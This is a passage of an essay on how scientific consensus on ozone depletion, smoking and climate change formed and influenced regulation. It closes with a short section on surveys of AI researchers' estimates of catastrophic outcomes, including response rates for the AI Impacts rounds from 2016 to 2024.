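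Measurements did not settle the dispute. Groups at the University of Wisconsin, Princeton University and DuPont analysed ground readings from 1970 to 1979 and found changes in total ozone of +0.8%, +1.7% and +1.0%, each with a margin of error that included zero. UNEP published the results in 1981. These results didn't refute the theory, because calculations that included other gases also predicted no significant change until after 2000.

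### What scientists agreed on when governments signed

The Vienna Convention committed countries to share research, but its negotiators could not agree on limits for CFCs. Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish such a strange result. Satellites had missed the loss, which Benedick attributes to software that rejected readings too far below what models predicted.

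In August 1986, eight people met in London for two days and agreed on a short summary of the science for policymakers, UNEP's *Possible Effects of Man's Activities on the Ozone Layer and Climate* (1986). The treaty's negotiators received it that December. It stated that CFCs last about a century, that their concentrations were rising, and that chlorine from them destroys ozone. It also predicted how total ozone would change over 70 years at different rates of growth in CFC emissions. The middle column below shows what each rate implies for yearly emissions.

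| Yearly growth in CFC emissions | Emissions after 70 years | Predicted loss of total ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unchanged | Almost none |
| 1.5% | 2.8 times as high | Less than 3% |
| 3% | 7.9 times as high | 10%, and rising quickly |

The same chemistry led to forecasts of almost no ozone loss or a serious loss, depending on future demand for CFCs. Zero growth in CFC emissions looked fairly safe because increases in methane and carbon dioxide would offset chlorine's effect on total ozone. But the drafters also reported newer models in which spring ozone near the North Pole fell by 11% by 2030 even with zero growth. Those models did not yet include rising carbon dioxide. Although negotiators did not know which forecast was right, they could see that limiting CFCs would rule out the worst ones.

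The drafters reported no significant trend in global ozone between 1970 and 1984. Measurements at 40 kilometres suggested a small decline, but their quality was doubtful. The drafters also acknowledged that no existing model had predicted the Antarctic hole or could explain it. The cause might have been chlorine or a change in air circulation, and until researchers knew which, they could not tell whether similar losses would occur in the rest of the world.

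They were too confident that ozone loss would stay proportional to chlorine until chlorine reached levels that even rapid growth would not produce for eighty years. They concluded that a sudden "chlorine catastrophe" was no longer a danger, but according to Benedick, ozone over Antarctica had already collapsed after chlorine passed about two parts per billion.

Benedick says that an international scientific consensus was essential, and he describes that consensus as an "accepted common body of data and analysis". Scientists agreed on how CFCs could destroy ozone and on what the models predicted under given assumptions, but not on how large the loss would be or whether it had begun. His account of the consensus is therefore compatible with his statement that the arguments for controlling CFCs "rested on unproven scientific theories".

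About 150 scientists from several countries spent more than a year producing this shared account, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a review of nearly 1,100 pages. Gibson (2015) introduces an interview in which Robert Watson, who attended the London meeting, explains how people came to think that ozone policy needed a single international assessment. The disagreement between the American and British reports in 1979 suggests why, since each delegation can choose the report that suits it when every government has its own.

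### The proof that came after the treaty

While diplomats were finishing the treaty in Montreal, scientists in Antarctica were measuring the ozone hole with balloons, aircraft and satellites. About two weeks after the signing, they announced preliminary results that showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, published a review of all earlier measurements. The panel found a small but significant loss over the populated northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and attributed the Antarctic hole to CFCs and halons, which are related compounds containing bromine.

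The models had not predicted the hole because they did not include reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, these reactions turn hydrogen chloride and similar compounds into forms of chlorine that attack ozone when sunlight returns. Molina and Rowland had warned in 1974 that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and that researchers knew essentially nothing about the effect of particles.

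When governments signed the treaty in September 1987, nobody could be sure what the expedition would find. Strong evidence arrived only six months later, so a sceptic could argue that a short delay would have done little harm and that the treaty is a weak example of acting before proof. But if the expedition had found that air circulation was causing the ozone loss, the case for the treaty would still have rested on models. Governments could also have lifted a needless limit at the next review, whereas they had no practical way to take chlorine out of the stratosphere.

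The lifetime of CFCs gives an idea of how long a mistake would last. In 1988 the stratosphere contained about three parts per billion of chlorine, of which roughly one was natural. If the other two came from gases that last 100 years, and all emissions stopped, the time for that part to fall by half would be

$$100 \times \ln 2 \approx 69 \text{ years}.$$

### How the treaty could be changed

The 1987 text covered eight chemicals, five CFCs and three halons. Industrialised countries had to return their use of the CFCs to the 1986 level by mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. They only had to freeze their use of halons. Developing countries that used little of either had ten more years to comply.

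Article 6 of the treaty, as given in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, requires member countries to assess the limits beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Before each assessment, panels of experts report to them on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which helped to organise the scientific assessments, quotes the requirement that countries use the "available" information, so they do not have to wait for certainty.

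The countries could then tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty through an "adjustment". They had to seek unanimity first, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it accounted for at least half of all members' use of the chemicals. An adjustment bound every member, including those that voted against it, without further ratification. Adding a chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

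The first review began early. In 1989 the chairs of four panels presented their findings to the member countries, and Watson explained how different limits would affect chlorine in the atmosphere, as UNEP's *Final Report* records. The figures from 1986 show roughly why the original cuts were too small. UNEP had calculated that CFC emissions at double the current rate would eventually raise chlorine to about 15 parts per billion, of which one was natural. Doubled emissions therefore accounted for 14 and emissions at the current rate for seven. If *f* is the fraction of mid-1980s emissions that continues, the eventual level is

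$$C = 1 + 7f.$$

With emissions cut by half, *C* is 4.5 parts per billion, higher than the 1988 level of three. Scientists now thought that the Antarctic hole would close only if chlorine returned to two parts per billion, which requires an *f* of one-seventh, a cut of about 86%. Even that cut would be too small, because chlorine also came from compounds that the treaty did not cover.

In London on 29 June 1990, governments agreed to phase out the CFCs and almost all uses of the halons that the treaty already controlled by 2000, with extra time for developing countries. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the decision, which cites the Article 6 assessments as its basis and took effect on 7 March 1991. An amendment adopted at the same meeting added other chemicals, including two common solvents,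 but did not come into force until August 1992.

Parson (1998), in *The Montreal Protocol*, calls this kind of system adaptive because its designers accept that they cannot fully know at the start what their goal will require. NIH's reviews had loosened its laboratory rules, while the ozone reviews tightened the limits, so a review clause need not favour either side of a dispute. Reviewers do need a measure to judge limits against, and the ozone panels could convert any proposed limit into parts per billion of chlorine.

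### Rival explanations of its success

*We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies science and diplomacy, reports that production of CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances has fallen by 98%. Benedick calls science the "indispensable element" in the treaty's success, and in one sense it was, since nobody would have suspected CFCs without it. The assessments impressed him enough that in 1987, a year before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was founded, he recommended a similar body for climate change.

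European governments had access to the same assessments as the Americans but still led the opposition to strong controls. Benedick says their position relied on the claims of a few chemical companies, and that his team once found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of a French manufacturer. In 1985 Britain stopped paying for the Antarctic research that had revealed the hole. The American chemical industry's trade association paid instead, because its members wanted an answer, whatever it was.

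In *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter of *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, Parson (2003) says the 1985 claims about ozone loss were first resolved the year after the treaty was signed. On this chronology, proof of damage helps explain the later phase-out but not the original signature. According to the publisher's summary of the book, Parson also credits an exchange between regulators and industry, in which each revision of the limits led firms to find new ways to do without the chemicals. The treaty's technology assessments encouraged this, and worldwide use fell by nearly 95% within ten years. Benedick describes the same inventiveness but makes science the driving force behind ozone policy. Parson's account better explains the speed of the phase-out, because atmospheric chemists could say how far chlorine had to fall, but industry still needed practical alternatives, such as a way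 to clean circuit boards without CFCs. AT&T and a small Florida company solved part of that problem with a solvent made from citrus fruit.

DuPont's early research into CFC substitutes probably softened its opposition to the treaty. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, points out that the company identified a leading replacement, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The site argues that the case for action came to depend less on scientific certainty and more on economic benefits. But the patent did not mean that the refrigerant was available to buy. Benedick says the 1987 targets were beyond the best technology then available, and that the treaty itself made research into alternatives profitable. Without a legal limit, few customers would have paid more for a substitute while CFCs remained cheap.

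American law gave companies another reason to change their position. In 1977, a year after the *Ethyl* decision on leaded petrol, Congress told EPA to regulate substances whose effect on the stratosphere "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, credits much of the wording on ozone to Radford Byerly, a congressional staff member, and says this wording made regulation under uncertainty the default. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, says an environmental lawyer's petition later compelled EPA to draw up a plan for the ozone layer long before the science was certain.

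In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. Benedick attributes this to the growing scientific consensus. The companies also faced possible American rules that would not bind their European competitors, and a treaty would remove that disadvantage. The timing is consistent with both motives. Even then, some officials in the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, but Reagan overruled them.

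DuPont's behaviour is the best evidence that consensus mattered to industry. In March 1988, days after the Ozone Trends Panel published its conclusions, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The conclusions came close to meeting the condition DuPont had set in 1975 for stopping. But the treaty was already going to eliminate half of DuPont's market in industrialised countries, so giving up the rest cost less than it would have before 1987.

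The treaty's trade measures mainly put pressure on countries outside the original group. Article 4 required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to restrict some products that contained them. A country that stayed out in order to sell cheap CFCs or refrigerators would lose many of its customers. This helps explain why more than 100 countries, most with little ozone research of their own, joined within a few years. Trade pressure was not enough for India and China. Early in the negotiations an Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution," and both countries joined only after the London meeting had created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

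## How agreement formed on smoking and climate change, and what followed

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol within about two years of the first full international assessment of the ozone layer. Scientists also came to agree publicly about smoking and climate change, but governments responded more slowly, and well-funded opponents spent decades denying that the agreement existed.

### From hospital interviews to a causal claim

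Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhausts, tarred roads or cigarettes. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients from London hospitals with 709 patients who did not have cancer. Interviewers matched each pair by sex and age group, usually within the same hospital, and asked both patients how much they had smoked.

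Nearly all the men had smoked at some time, so the comparison between smokers and non-smokers depended on small numbers. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers (0.3%), compared with 27 of the 649 men without it (4.2%). The groups differed more clearly in heavy smoking, since 26% of the smokers with lung cancer had smoked the equivalent of at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the smokers without it. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing the disease.

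Studies that start with sick people and look back can mislead, because patients may misremember their habits and the comparison group may be unusual. To avoid these problems, Doll and Hill asked about 60,000 British doctors in 1951 how much they smoked, then tracked deaths among the roughly 40,000 who replied. Burney (1959), the US Surgeon General, cited yearly lung cancer death rates from the study of 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. People who quit had a lower risk than those who continued, especially if they had quit at least ten years earlier.

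### Fisher's hidden cause, and how strong it would have to be

R. A. Fisher, who had developed much of the modern theory of experiments, thought these results justified more research but not public warnings. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (Fisher, 1958), he argued that only an experiment that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain could rule out other explanations, and nobody could ethically run one. He suggested that the early stages of lung cancer might cause a slight irritation that people relieved by smoking, but thought it more likely that some people's genes gave them both a taste for cigarettes and a susceptibility to cancer.

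He also found an awkward result in the first London study. Fewer of the cancer patients than of the others said that they inhaled, which is strange if smoke causes cancer by reaching the lungs. Doll and Hill had then left the question out of their survey of doctors, and Fisher was right to complain about that. (Two later studies did record inhaling, and among people who smoked the same amount, inhalers had higher death rates.)

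Fisher accepted that a person might sensibly give up smoking as insurance against a danger nobody could measure. He objected to using public money to frighten a hundred million smokers without certain knowledge. In letters from 1957, reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), he wrote that the real menace was the creation of "states of frantic alarm". Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid adviser to tobacco manufacturers, but his argument still needed an answer.

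The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors supplied one in 1959. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues asked how common Fisher's gene would have to be among smokers. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that the gene causes all the extra cancer. Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who carry it and *p*₀ the share of non-smokers, and let *a* be the cancer risk of carriers and *b* the lower risk of everyone else. The ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk is then

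$$R = \frac{p_1 a + (1-p_1)\,b}{p_0 a + (1-p_0)\,b} \le \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The ratio *R* is largest when people without the gene never get lung cancer. In that case *b* is zero and *R* equals *p*₁/*p*₀.

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For a gene to explain this difference instead of smoking, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it. If 12% of non-smokers carried it, 108% of smokers would have to, which is impossible. The heaviest smokers had about sixty times the risk of non-smokers, so a gene that explained their cancers could be present in at most one non-smoker in sixty.

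The gene would also have to multiply a carrier's risk of cancer at least ninefold. According to Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, Cornfield proved only the first condition, and others added the second later. Statisticians have since combined them. If *u* is the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ and *v* is the ratio *a*/*b*, then

$$R \le \frac{uv}{u+v-1}.$$

If *u* and *v* are equal, each must be about 17.5 for *R* to reach nine. In 2008 geneticists found a variant of the kind Fisher had imagined, associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer. Each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by about 30%, far too little to explain a ninefold difference.

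Leppälä says the 1959 paper "dealt a deathblow" to Fisher's hypothesis. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* credits time trends instead, because lung cancer had multiplied within a few decades and a population's genes do not change that fast. Fisher had anticipated this objection. He attributed much of the increase to X-rays and urban life, and pointed out that lung cancer was rising faster in men although smoking was spreading faster among women. The likely reason is that lung cancer appears long after people start smoking. Women took up cigarettes later than men, and their lung cancer deaths climbed steeply in the following decades.

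The two arguments are strongest together, because a gene would have had to be extraordinarily powerful and also spread through the population within a generation. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, notes that Cornfield and his colleagues could not truly refute every objection. They showed instead that each piece of evidence was more probable if smoking caused cancer than if a rival explanation were true. The closest thing to a direct test of Fisher's idea was a 1996 study of identical twins in which only one twin in each pair smoked. It found more lung cancer in the smokers.

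### Ten scientists without a stated opinion

By 1959 official bodies had begun to accept that smoking causes lung cancer. An American study group had reviewed sixteen studies from five countries and found that excessive smoking caused the disease, and Surgeon General Burney endorsed this finding in 1957. The Royal College of Physicians in London reached a similar conclusion in 1962. That summer Burney's successor, Luther Terry, announced a new committee to review all the evidence.

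Surgeon General Terry's staff met medical associations, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, to consider a list of more than 150 scientists for the committee. Any organisation could strike out a name without giving a reason, according to the committee's report, the U.S. Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health* (1964). The participants took particular care to remove anyone who had taken a public position on the issue. Terry picked ten people from the remaining names. *The Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health* (Terry, 1983) recalls that all ten accepted, and that Terry stayed out of their deliberations although he was nominally the chairman. Half of them smoked, according to PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans to the deadly dangers*.

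Donald Shopland, who worked for the committee, told the Cancer History Project that this method eliminated nearly everyone who had done research on smoking. The members made up for this by consulting 155 outside experts, including Doll and several of his critics. They also invited the tobacco companies to send evidence. The method was still reasonable, because the industry had been free to veto members and so could hardly claim that the government had chosen them for their opinions.

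The committee's only task was to assess the hazard. The organisations had agreed to leave recommendations to a second phase, which would need people with different skills. Its members wrote that statistics alone could not prove causation, and used five criteria to judge whether an association was causal:

| Criterion | Evidence on lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Of 29 studies that compared patients with other people, 28 found more cigarette smokers among the patients |
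| Strength | In seven studies that followed 1.1 million men, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers |
| Specificity | Smoking raised the lung cancer rate far more than most other death rates, though it was associated with many diseases |
| Timing | People began smoking long before they fell ill |
| Coherence | The results fitted the spread of cigarettes, animal experiments and damage found at autopsy |

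No single criterion was enough, and specificity was the weakest. The statistician Joseph Berkson found it "quite incredible" that smoking should cause so many diseases. His objection now looks poor because smoke contains many chemicals and reaches many organs.

The committee called smoking a cause of lung cancer in men but did not say the same of coronary heart disease. In the seven studies, about 1,660 more smokers had died of lung cancer than the non-smokers' rate predicted, and about 4,750 more had died of coronary disease. But smokers died of coronary disease at only 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers. By Cornfield's reasoning, a difference in diet or exercise could explain a ratio of 1.7 far more easily than a ratio of ten. Scientists therefore agreed first about lung cancer, for which the evidence was clearer, although it accounted for only about a third as many excess deaths as coronary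 disease.

### What followed the smoking reports

Specialists had largely agreed about lung cancer by the late 1950s, and outsiders could see the agreement by 1962 in Britain and 1964 in the United States. The main rules came over the next half-century:

| Year | Statement or rule |
|---|---|
| 1957 | US Surgeon General accepts that excessive smoking is one cause of lung cancer |
| 1962 | Royal College of Physicians reports; Italy bans tobacco advertising |
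| 1964 | US committee reports |
| 1965 | Britain bans cigarette advertising on television |
| 1966 | US law requires a warning on cigarette packets |
| 1971 | US ban on broadcast advertising takes effect |
| 1990 | US bans smoking on nearly all domestic flights |
| 2009 | Congress lets the Food and Drug Administration set standards for cigarettes |

The 1964 report helped to produce the warning label. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, announced a strict warning within months, and Congress replaced it with a milder one. But the United States took another 45 years to give an agency power over what cigarettes contain, and scientists' doubts about whether smoking causes lung cancer cannot explain that delay. Cornfield and his colleagues had predicted the difficulty, writing that people would generally have regarded the hazard as beyond dispute if the same evidence had concerned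 a new product without a large industry behind it.

Agreement about the hazard did not guarantee a good technical standard either. In 1967 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a uniform test for tar and nicotine, which used a machine that took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in their filters, which diluted the smoke and lowered the machine's readings. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips and inhaled more deeply to get the nicotine they wanted, so "light" cigarettes did little or nothing for their health. The test was repeatable, and the harm from tar was widely accepted, but the readings did not reflect how much tar smokers inhaled. The commission withdrew its support for the test in 2008.

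### How the IPCC writes a report

Climate scientists needed a more elaborate process than the ten-man committee that reviewed the research on smoking. They met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, and those meetings led to the creation of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, one of several proposals for a similar body on AI, says that the IPCC took nearly a decade of preparation and then two more years to produce its first report.

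Governments first approve an outline of each IPCC report. They and other organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of experts selects them for expertise and for a balance of countries, disciplines and institutions, as Bommasani describes. The authors work in three groups, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways of limiting it. They review published research and do not carry out new studies. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors answered more than 78,000 comments.

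Government delegates then meet the authors for about a week to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They can reword or drop passages, but the authors must confirm that each sentence still agrees with the full report, which the governments accept as a whole without editing. This process gives the summary unusual authority, but it also lets governments remove things they dislike. In 2014, delegates cut figures showing emissions by countries' income level from a summary, although the figures stayed in the full report.

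Authors express uncertainty on two scales. For confidence, they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They combine the ratings into a level from "very low" to "very high" confidence. The separate ratings show readers when experts agree on the basis of thin evidence. When the authors can estimate a probability, they use a likelihood scale:

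| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms make it possible to follow a judgement over time. In 1995 the IPCC wrote only that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". In 2001 it said that people had "likely" caused most of the recent warming, and it raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. By 2021 it described human influence on warming as unequivocal. However, when the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed ordinary readers sentences from IPCC reports, the readers tended to take "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%.

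### Counting climate scientists and their papers

The IPCC reports state what their authors agree on but not how many other scientists agree, so several researchers have tried to count those who do.

The historian Naomi Oreskes read the abstracts of 928 papers on "global climate change" that scientific journals published between 1993 and 2003. In 2004 she reported that 75% accepted, explicitly or by implication, that people were changing the climate. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and no paper disagreed. Her sample was small and she classified the papers by judgement, but if a substantial number of scientists had disagreed, she should have found some papers that did.

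Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman sent a short online survey to 10,257 earth scientists and received 3,146 replies. Of all respondents, 82% thought human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among climate specialists who published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77 (97%) thought so. This suggests that people closer to the evidence were more convinced, but the widely cited 97% comes from 77 people, and the survey did not define "significant".

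In 2013 the cognitive scientist John Cook and his colleagues published a much larger count, and it became the most disputed. Volunteers classified 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011:

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 3,896 | 32.6% |
| Took no position | 7,930 | 66.4% |
| Rejected it | 78 | 0.7% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 40 | 0.3% |

Cook's team left out the papers that took no position and calculated the share of the rest that endorsed human-caused warming:

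$$\frac{3{,}896}{3{,}896 + 78 + 40} = 97.1\%.$$

Critics objected that the calculation left out two-thirds of the papers. With those papers included, the share is 32.6%. The geographer David Legates and his colleagues counted only abstracts that explicitly said people had caused most of the warming since 1950, and found 41, or 0.3% of the total. The economist Richard Tol criticised the sampling and the consistency of the volunteers' ratings, although he did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported the view that people were causing warming.

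Cook's team replied that scientists seldom use an abstract to repeat what their colleagues already accept. A researcher writing about how warming affects trout need not explain why the planet is warming. The team had also asked authors to rate their own full papers. Of the 2,142 papers rated this way, only 35.5% took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. Only about one in seven of the authors contacted had answered, so this check was useful but not decisive.

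The 32.6% figure is based on treating silence as doubt, which makes little sense, since by that method most biology papers would count against evolution. But leaving out the silent papers means assuming that their authors hold much the same views as the rest, which the abstracts cannot prove. Among the papers that took a side, endorsements outnumbered rejections by fifty to one, and this comparison depends least on how anyone treats the silent papers.

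In 2021, the writer Mark Lynas and two colleagues used a different counting rule. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012, removed 282 that were not about climate science, and found that four of the remaining 2,718 (0.15%) were sceptical. They reported a consensus above 99%, which counts papers that took no position as agreeing, the opposite of what Cook's critics did. The figure stays above 99% if those papers are left out, so the choice of rule matters much less here.

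All these studies measured agreement that people are warming the planet, not agreement about how bad the warming will be. For more than thirty years, scientists became steadily surer of the hazard without becoming much more precise about its size. In 1979 an American panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and did not narrow the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C until 2021.

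### Networks of citations and ten-second surveys

Counting papers works only if somebody can classify them. In 2010, the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a method that does not require anyone to read the papers. They mapped which papers on a question cite one another and used a measure called modularity to see how sharply the network splits into groups. Modularity is the share of citations that stay within a group minus the share expected by chance. With two equal groups of papers, half of all citations would stay within a group by chance, so modularity is 0.4 if 90% do (0.9 − 0.5) and 0.05 if 55% do. After allowing for the size of the network, Shwed and Bearman took a lasting fall in modularity as a sign that consensus had formed.

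They checked the method on questions that scientists regard as settled, such as whether smoking or coffee causes cancer, then applied it to disputes over mobile phones and vaccines. The method can date an agreement even if nobody surveyed scientists at the time. But Jeroen Bruggeman and two colleagues objected that groups that don't cite each other may be studying different things rather than disagreeing, and that opponents in an argument may cite each other constantly.

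The philosopher Peter Vickers thinks it is better to ask many scientists one simple question. In June 2023 he and his colleagues invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to rate the statement that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. A colleague at each institution sent the invitations, and answering took about ten seconds. The team received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 34%, and published the method in 2024.

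A survey like this is quick, and researchers could repeat it each year to track changes in opinion. It also reaches scientists who would never sit on a panel. But most respondents are not specialists in the question, and a five-point scale doesn't record their reasons. The method would suit claims that scientists in many fields can judge more than claims that depend on technical details.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

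A perfect measurement of consensus would still not show whether the scientists are right, since they may agree because they depend on the same funder or fear the same colleagues. The philosopher Boaz Miller argued in 2013 that shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when the consensus meets three conditions. The people who agree must mean the same thing by their terms and use the same standards of evidence. Their conclusion must appear to rest on several independent kinds of evidence. They must also be socially diverse, so that a common interest or prejudice is an unlikely explanation.

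The smoking consensus meets these conditions well. Interviews, long-term studies, animal experiments and autopsies supported it, and smokers and non-smokers from several countries accepted it. The consensus on human-caused warming also draws on independent evidence, from thermometers, satellites, ice cores and physics, although critics say that climate scientists lean to one side politically. The experts' unanimous vote for swine flu vaccination in 1976 is a weaker case, because they had only one outbreak and some theories about the timing of epidemics to go on.

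*Masking Disagreement among Experts*, John Beatty's study of the 1956 radiation panel, describes a different weakness, which is that committee members can agree to let a position stand as the group's without each believing it. They may do this to protect their field's standing or to give officials a clear answer. Someone who reads only the joint statement cannot tell this from real agreement.

One remedy is to publish the disagreement. Alfred Moore and Beatty suggested in 2010 that outsiders should also ask whether the dissenters accept the group's position as a fair outcome of the discussion. Dissenters who say "I still disagree, but they heard my case" are more reassuring than apparent unanimity. The IPCC discloses some disagreement through its agreement ratings and published review comments, although line-by-line approval gives governments their own reasons to play it down.

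### Whether visible agreement changes policy

Opponents of regulation have acted as though public agreement threatened them. American tobacco companies, growers and warehousemen set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954. Its scientific director, Little (1960), wrote in *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* that it had awarded about $3.5 million in research grants in six years. Much of this money paid for real science, but the grants also let the industry say the question was still open. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, British American Tobacco still said in 2003 that the mechanism by which smoking might cause disease had not been "scientifically established".

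Opponents of climate policy used the same approach. In 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty, because voters would change their views if they thought the science was settled. Such campaigns are most useful when people believe that a rule requires consensus. A company can then hold off a rule by keeping a few credible scientists disagreeing in public, which costs far less than showing that its product is safe.

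Luntz may have overestimated how much voters would change their views. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change, and others also read that 88% agree it is a crisis. The first message corrected people's estimates of the consensus by about half a standard deviation. It moved their own beliefs about climate change by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the crisis message made no difference. Years of repetition might do more than the single online message tested here, but telling the public about a consensus is evidently not enough to win support for a policy.

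Governments had already tried to remove scientific certainty as a condition for action. Under Article 3 of the 1992 United Nations climate convention, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason" for postponing precautions, though policies should be cost-effective. As with ozone, governments agreed to the treaty before scientists had proof of the human effect. The IPCC had not yet attributed any warming to people, and had said in its first report that clear detection of the human effect was unlikely for a decade or more.

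But the convention set no binding limits on emissions. Rich countries accepted only an aim of returning theirs to 1990 levels. In 1997, after the IPCC had found a "discernible human influence" on climate, the Kyoto Protocol gave those countries binding targets, but the United States never ratified it. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Chemical companies had found something close to a cheap substitute for CFCs, but neither the 1992 disclaimer nor the growing consensus gave countries one for coal and oil.

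Some technical standards that reduced emissions did not depend on climate science. Congress ordered fuel-economy standards for cars in 1975 to save oil after the Arab embargo. Consensus mattered more when regulators later wanted to limit greenhouse gases directly. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that these gases endangered public health and welfare, relying heavily on reports by the IPCC and American scientific bodies. The D.C. Circuit, the court that had upheld the leaded petrol rule, upheld this finding too in 2012. Although the consensus had helped defend the finding in court, it did not prevent the agency from moving to withdraw it under a later government in 2025, arguing mainly that the law had never given it this power.

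Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, doubts that more research would have settled such disputes sooner. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argues that nature is so complicated that respectable evidence can be found for several positions. An ecologist and a plant geneticist may reach different conclusions about a genetically modified crop because they study different things, and each side of a political dispute can cite the discipline that supports it. New research may also reveal new complications, as at Yucca Mountain, the proposed American store for nuclear waste, where years of work left scientists less certain how fast water seeps through the rock. Sarewitz recommends that politicians first argue openly about values, then ask scientists how to reach the goal they have chosen.

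His account fits the climate dispute after about 2000 better than it fits smoking in the 1950s. Research settled whether cigarettes cause lung cancer, and without that research nobody would have had a good reason to restrict them. But by the time of the Kyoto Protocol, much of the climate argument was about who should pay, and a narrower estimate of warming could not have settled that. Opponents still had a reason to present the argument as scientific, because "the evidence is uncertain" is easier to defend in public than "my industry should not bear the cost".

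## What surveys of AI experts have measured, 2016 to 2026

Most questions in surveys of AI experts are about things that have not happened, such as machines outperforming people at every job or humans losing control of them. Nobody can yet check the answers against measurements, whereas surveys of climate scientists covered warming that thermometers had already recorded. The AI surveys are still the best evidence of how many AI researchers take catastrophe seriously.

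### Four rounds of one questionnaire

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run the longest series of these surveys. It asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences how fast AI will progress and how good or bad the results will be. AI Impacts collected answers for its latest round in December 2024, but the paper reporting them, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, did not come out until September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the response figures for that round.

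| Round | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median chance of an outcome like extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% |

AI Impacts analysed only 1,580 of the replies to its 2024 survey, because it had invited some people by mistake. The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The wider pool seems not to have changed the results much, since the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held opinions very similar to those of the whole sample.

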